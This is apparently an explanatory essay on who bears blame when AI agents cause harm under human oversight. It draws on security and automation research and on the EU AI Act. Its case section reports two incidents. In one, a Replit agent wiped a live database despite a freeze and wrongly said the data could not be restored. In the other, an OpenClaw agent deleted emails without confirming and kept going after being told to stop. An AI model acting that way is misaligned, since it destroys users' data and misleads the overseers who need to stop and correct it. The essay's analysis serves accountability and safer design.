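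Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle in which security staff thought users were inherently insecure and told them as little as possible. Users then had to guess what needed protecting, and often took less care with customer databases than with personnel files. Their mistakes confirmed the security staff's low opinion of them and led to stricter rules, which took more effort to follow. Adams and Sasse concluded that designers should look for the cause of insecure behaviour in the password system and its fit with people's work. The technology company decided to introduce a single login for people with many passwords.

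The study relies on explanations from users, who have an obvious motive to blame the system. But employees at the construction firm, where the threats were easy to see, took exemplary care of their own passwords. That is hard to explain if users are careless by nature.

One interview suggests how people may respond to the threat of blame. The technology company gave everyone a personal password partly so that it could trace their actions, but most users had never considered this. The only user who had considered it sometimes logged in as a colleague, so that the colleague would "get it in the neck" if anything went wrong. An overseer who fears blame could similarly write a broad standing rule, so that no individual approval is recorded under her name.

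### Finding where the person failed

In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), Cranor turned this way of thinking into a checklist. She started from Wogalter's model of how people respond to warnings and added two common causes of failure in computer security: the person may be unable to do the task, or an attacker or a fault may interfere with the message. The table adapts her checklist to an agent's overseer.

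| Part of the framework | Question about the overseer |
|---|---|
| Communication | Did the software ask or warn her, and did the agent wait for her answer? |
| Impediments | What else was competing for her attention? Did anything block or falsify the message? |
| Personal characteristics | What did she know about the task and the system? |
| Intentions | Did she believe the message and have a reason to act on it? |
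| Capabilities | Was she able to do what it required? |
| Delivery | Did she notice the message and read all of it? |
| Processing | Did she understand it and know what to do? |
| Application | Did she remember her training and see that it applied? |
| Behaviour | Did her action work, and could she tell? |

Cranor wanted designers to use the checklist as part of a longer process. They list every point at which security depends on a person, then consider whether software could do each job instead. For the jobs that remain, they look for likely failures and change the design to prevent them. If people still fail too often, they reconsider automation, because a program they had rejected as unreliable may still be better than a person. In Anthropic's trial, for example, the automated check missed some dangerous commands, but the human testers missed far more.

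When Cranor applied the framework to password rules, she found that most people knew and understood them. The most serious failure was one of capability, since people can't memorise many random-looking passwords. Neither more training in the rules nor punishment would have helped with that.

Cranor's framework is deliberately loose about how its parts affect one another, and it leaves open who should answer for a failure. She wrote that researchers still had to test whether security engineers would find it useful. But her view that a missing message is probably at least partly responsible when nothing prompted the person to act matters a great deal for agents.

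### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains why the operator often gets the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But managers had known about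 the clogged filters that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever he lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that type.

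Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes. She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame, that of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. By the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish chose a few famous accidents and relied heavily on American news coverage, so her work can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. But it suggests that organisations should be most suspicious of the explanations they reach in the first few days.

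### Relying on people without giving them the means

Rules that require human oversight can produce the same result. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies nevertheless make questionable algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to frontline staff. In one of his examples, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false match by face-recognition software, and officials blamed poor detective work.

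Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review the justification and the evidence before the agency could go ahead.

Much of the research behind Green's first point concerns people who receive a single prediction, such as a risk score for a defendant. His conclusion is too pessimistic for some agent oversight, since volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues stopped about 76% of unsafe requests when they had the most informative screen. But he is right about the burden of proof. A company that says a person will catch an agent's mistakes should have to show how many that person catches, and tests with planted mistakes can provide at least a rough figure.

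In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues similarly complained that the companies that build agents tell users to review outputs and double-check for mistakes but give them few tools for doing it. Users have to do their own work while following a long record of the agent's steps, judging whether each one is safe, and foreseeing the consequences.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that using agents weakens the skills that overseers need. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that operators of automated systems lose practice and so are least prepared when the automation fails. Two of the three Air France pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft. There is still little evidence of the same effect in people who use AI agents, and some of it is self-reported. If the effect is real, a company could blame an overseer for lacking a skill that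 its own tools had weakened.

The paper's proposals for organisations include these:

- **Expertise.** Only people who know the subject should oversee the agent, and they should regularly do the same work without AI to stay in practice.
- **Rotation.** Overseers should switch between assisted and unassisted work, and several people should share long or high-stakes tasks in shifts.
- **Separation of roles.** Nobody who benefits from an approval should be the one to give it, and managers should drop output targets that penalise careful review.

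Separating roles is the hardest of these to apply to a developer who runs her own agent, because she gains the most from a quick approval. A colleague could review changes to a live database for her, but he would know less about what she had asked the agent to do, so he would need a more detailed request, which would take longer to read.

### The case for holding overseers to account

An overseer can still be at fault. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Elish points out that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Uber should have expected her attention to fade, but she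 was still wrong to use her phone when her job was to watch the road.

Accountability may also make people more careful. Cranor lists rewards and punishments among the ways an organisation can motivate its staff, and participants in the study by Busse and colleagues made fewer wrong choices when they could lose money. Elish agrees that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers and managers.

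Users also choose some of their own settings. A developer who reads a clear warning, switches to bypass mode and gives her agent access to the only copy of a customer database has made a real decision before the agent does anything. The product's maker may share the responsibility if bypass mode was the only practical way to avoid hundreds of prompts. The maker's share is smaller if she could have used a sandbox or a sensible automated check but didn't.

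### When blame is fair

These arguments suggest five conditions an organisation should check before it blames an overseer for a decision.

| Condition | What she needed | Example of its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The facts that made the action dangerous | The prompt shows an ordinary build command that secretly reads her login keys |
| Time | A load that let her read the request | She has 20 minutes for 200 prompts |
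| Competence | The knowledge to judge this kind of action | A sales assistant has to approve database commands |
| Authority | The power to refuse without being penalised | Her manager complains whenever the agent stops |
| A way to stop the agent | A control that works from where she is | The agent treats "stop" as one more message to interpret |

If an overseer lacked something she needed to do the job, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever could have supplied it. That is usually the product's maker for information and the stop control, and the employer for time, competence and authority. An overseer who knew she lacked something and told nobody may bear some responsibility too, unless her earlier complaints had changed nothing.

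The conditions apply to a particular decision, which may not be the last one before the harm. An overseer who approved a bad command after 150 prompts may have had no fair chance to spot it, while the manager who set that workload a month earlier had plenty of time to consider it.

Even when all five conditions hold, a bad approval doesn't prove negligence, because careful people also make mistakes. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so an employer that disciplined people for doing the same might be punishing them for what most of their colleagues would have done. Blame is fair only if the overseer also took less care than a reasonable colleague would have.

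### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 concerns the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must either build in the necessary measures or specify them for the customer. Overseers must be able to:

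- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

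Together, the two articles cover information, competence, authority and a way to stop the system. They cover time only indirectly, through the deployer's duty to provide support, and they set no maximum load or minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether anyone can realistically do it at every decision.

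Neither article applies yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that postponed them took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
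| AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The amending regulation doesn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some products in the second group if other EU law protects people at least as well. It also rewrites a broader duty on providers and deployers of AI systems in general, who must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

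A system's risk category depends mainly on what people use it for. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that reorganises a login module or tidies a personal inbox usually would not. So for most agents that developers and office workers use, the two articles are a useful model for company policy but won't settle who was responsible for an accident.

### Two agents that deleted data

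In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. This dealt with the excessive access that Wang and colleagues blame for the incident. Replit also promised a planning mode in which the agent couldn't change anything.

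In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages and, as Yan notes, did not stop when she told it to. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. She had tried the agent on a small test inbox first. She believed her real inbox was so large that the agent had condensed the conversation to save space and lost her instruction to confirm.

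| Cranor's question | Replit | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software ask before acting? | No | No, although she had told it to |
| Did anything interfere with the messages? | The agent wrongly said that recovery was impossible | The program probably dropped her instruction |
| Did the person understand the danger? | He had ordered a freeze | She noticed the deletions and tried to stop them |
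| Could the person prevent the harm? | Not once the agent had decided to run the command | Not from her phone |
| Could the person tell what had happened? | Only after testing the agent's claim | Yes, as it was happening |
| Could software have done the job? | Yes, by keeping the agent away from live data | Yes, by enforcing confirmation outside the model |

In both cases, the person relied on a written instruction to restrict the agent, but the software around the agent didn't enforce it. Neither person got a warning, so the usual remedies for inattentive overseers, such as clearer wording or training, would not have helped.

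Replit bears most of the responsibility for the first incident. Lemkin chose to let an experimental tool work on data he cared about, but the company had designed a product in which a development task could destroy a live database. Responsibility is more mixed in the second case. Yue had the expertise to know that an agent can lose an instruction, but she chose to give it access to her real inbox, which she herself called a rookie mistake. That choice is open to criticism, but it would be unfair to blame her for the emails the agent deleted after she told it to stop, because she had no stop control within reach.

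These accounts come from the two users and from a chief executive responding to bad publicity, so they may leave out important details. The agents' explanations are even less reliable. Replit's agent said it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its behaviour may not match what caused it.

### Questions for an incident review

If reviewers begin by asking who approved the action, they will often stop once they have an answer. They should save the logs and the exact text of any prompt, then work through these questions in order.

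1. What did the agent do, according to the system's records and not the agent's own account?
2. Which permission, rule or default made the action possible, and who chose it?
3. Did the software ask anyone before the agent acted? If not, why not?
4. What was on the overseer's screen, and did it include the fact that made the action dangerous?
5. How many requests had she already answered that day, and what else was she trying to do?
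6. Had anyone checked that she could judge this kind of request?
7. What would a refusal have cost her?
8. Did anyone try to stop the agent, and how long did it take to work?
9. Do her colleagues make the same decision when they see the same request, safely disconnected, among ordinary ones?
10. Had anyone complained about this problem or found a way around it before, and what did the organisation do?
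11. What change would have prevented the harm even if she had made the same decision, who will make that change, and by what date?
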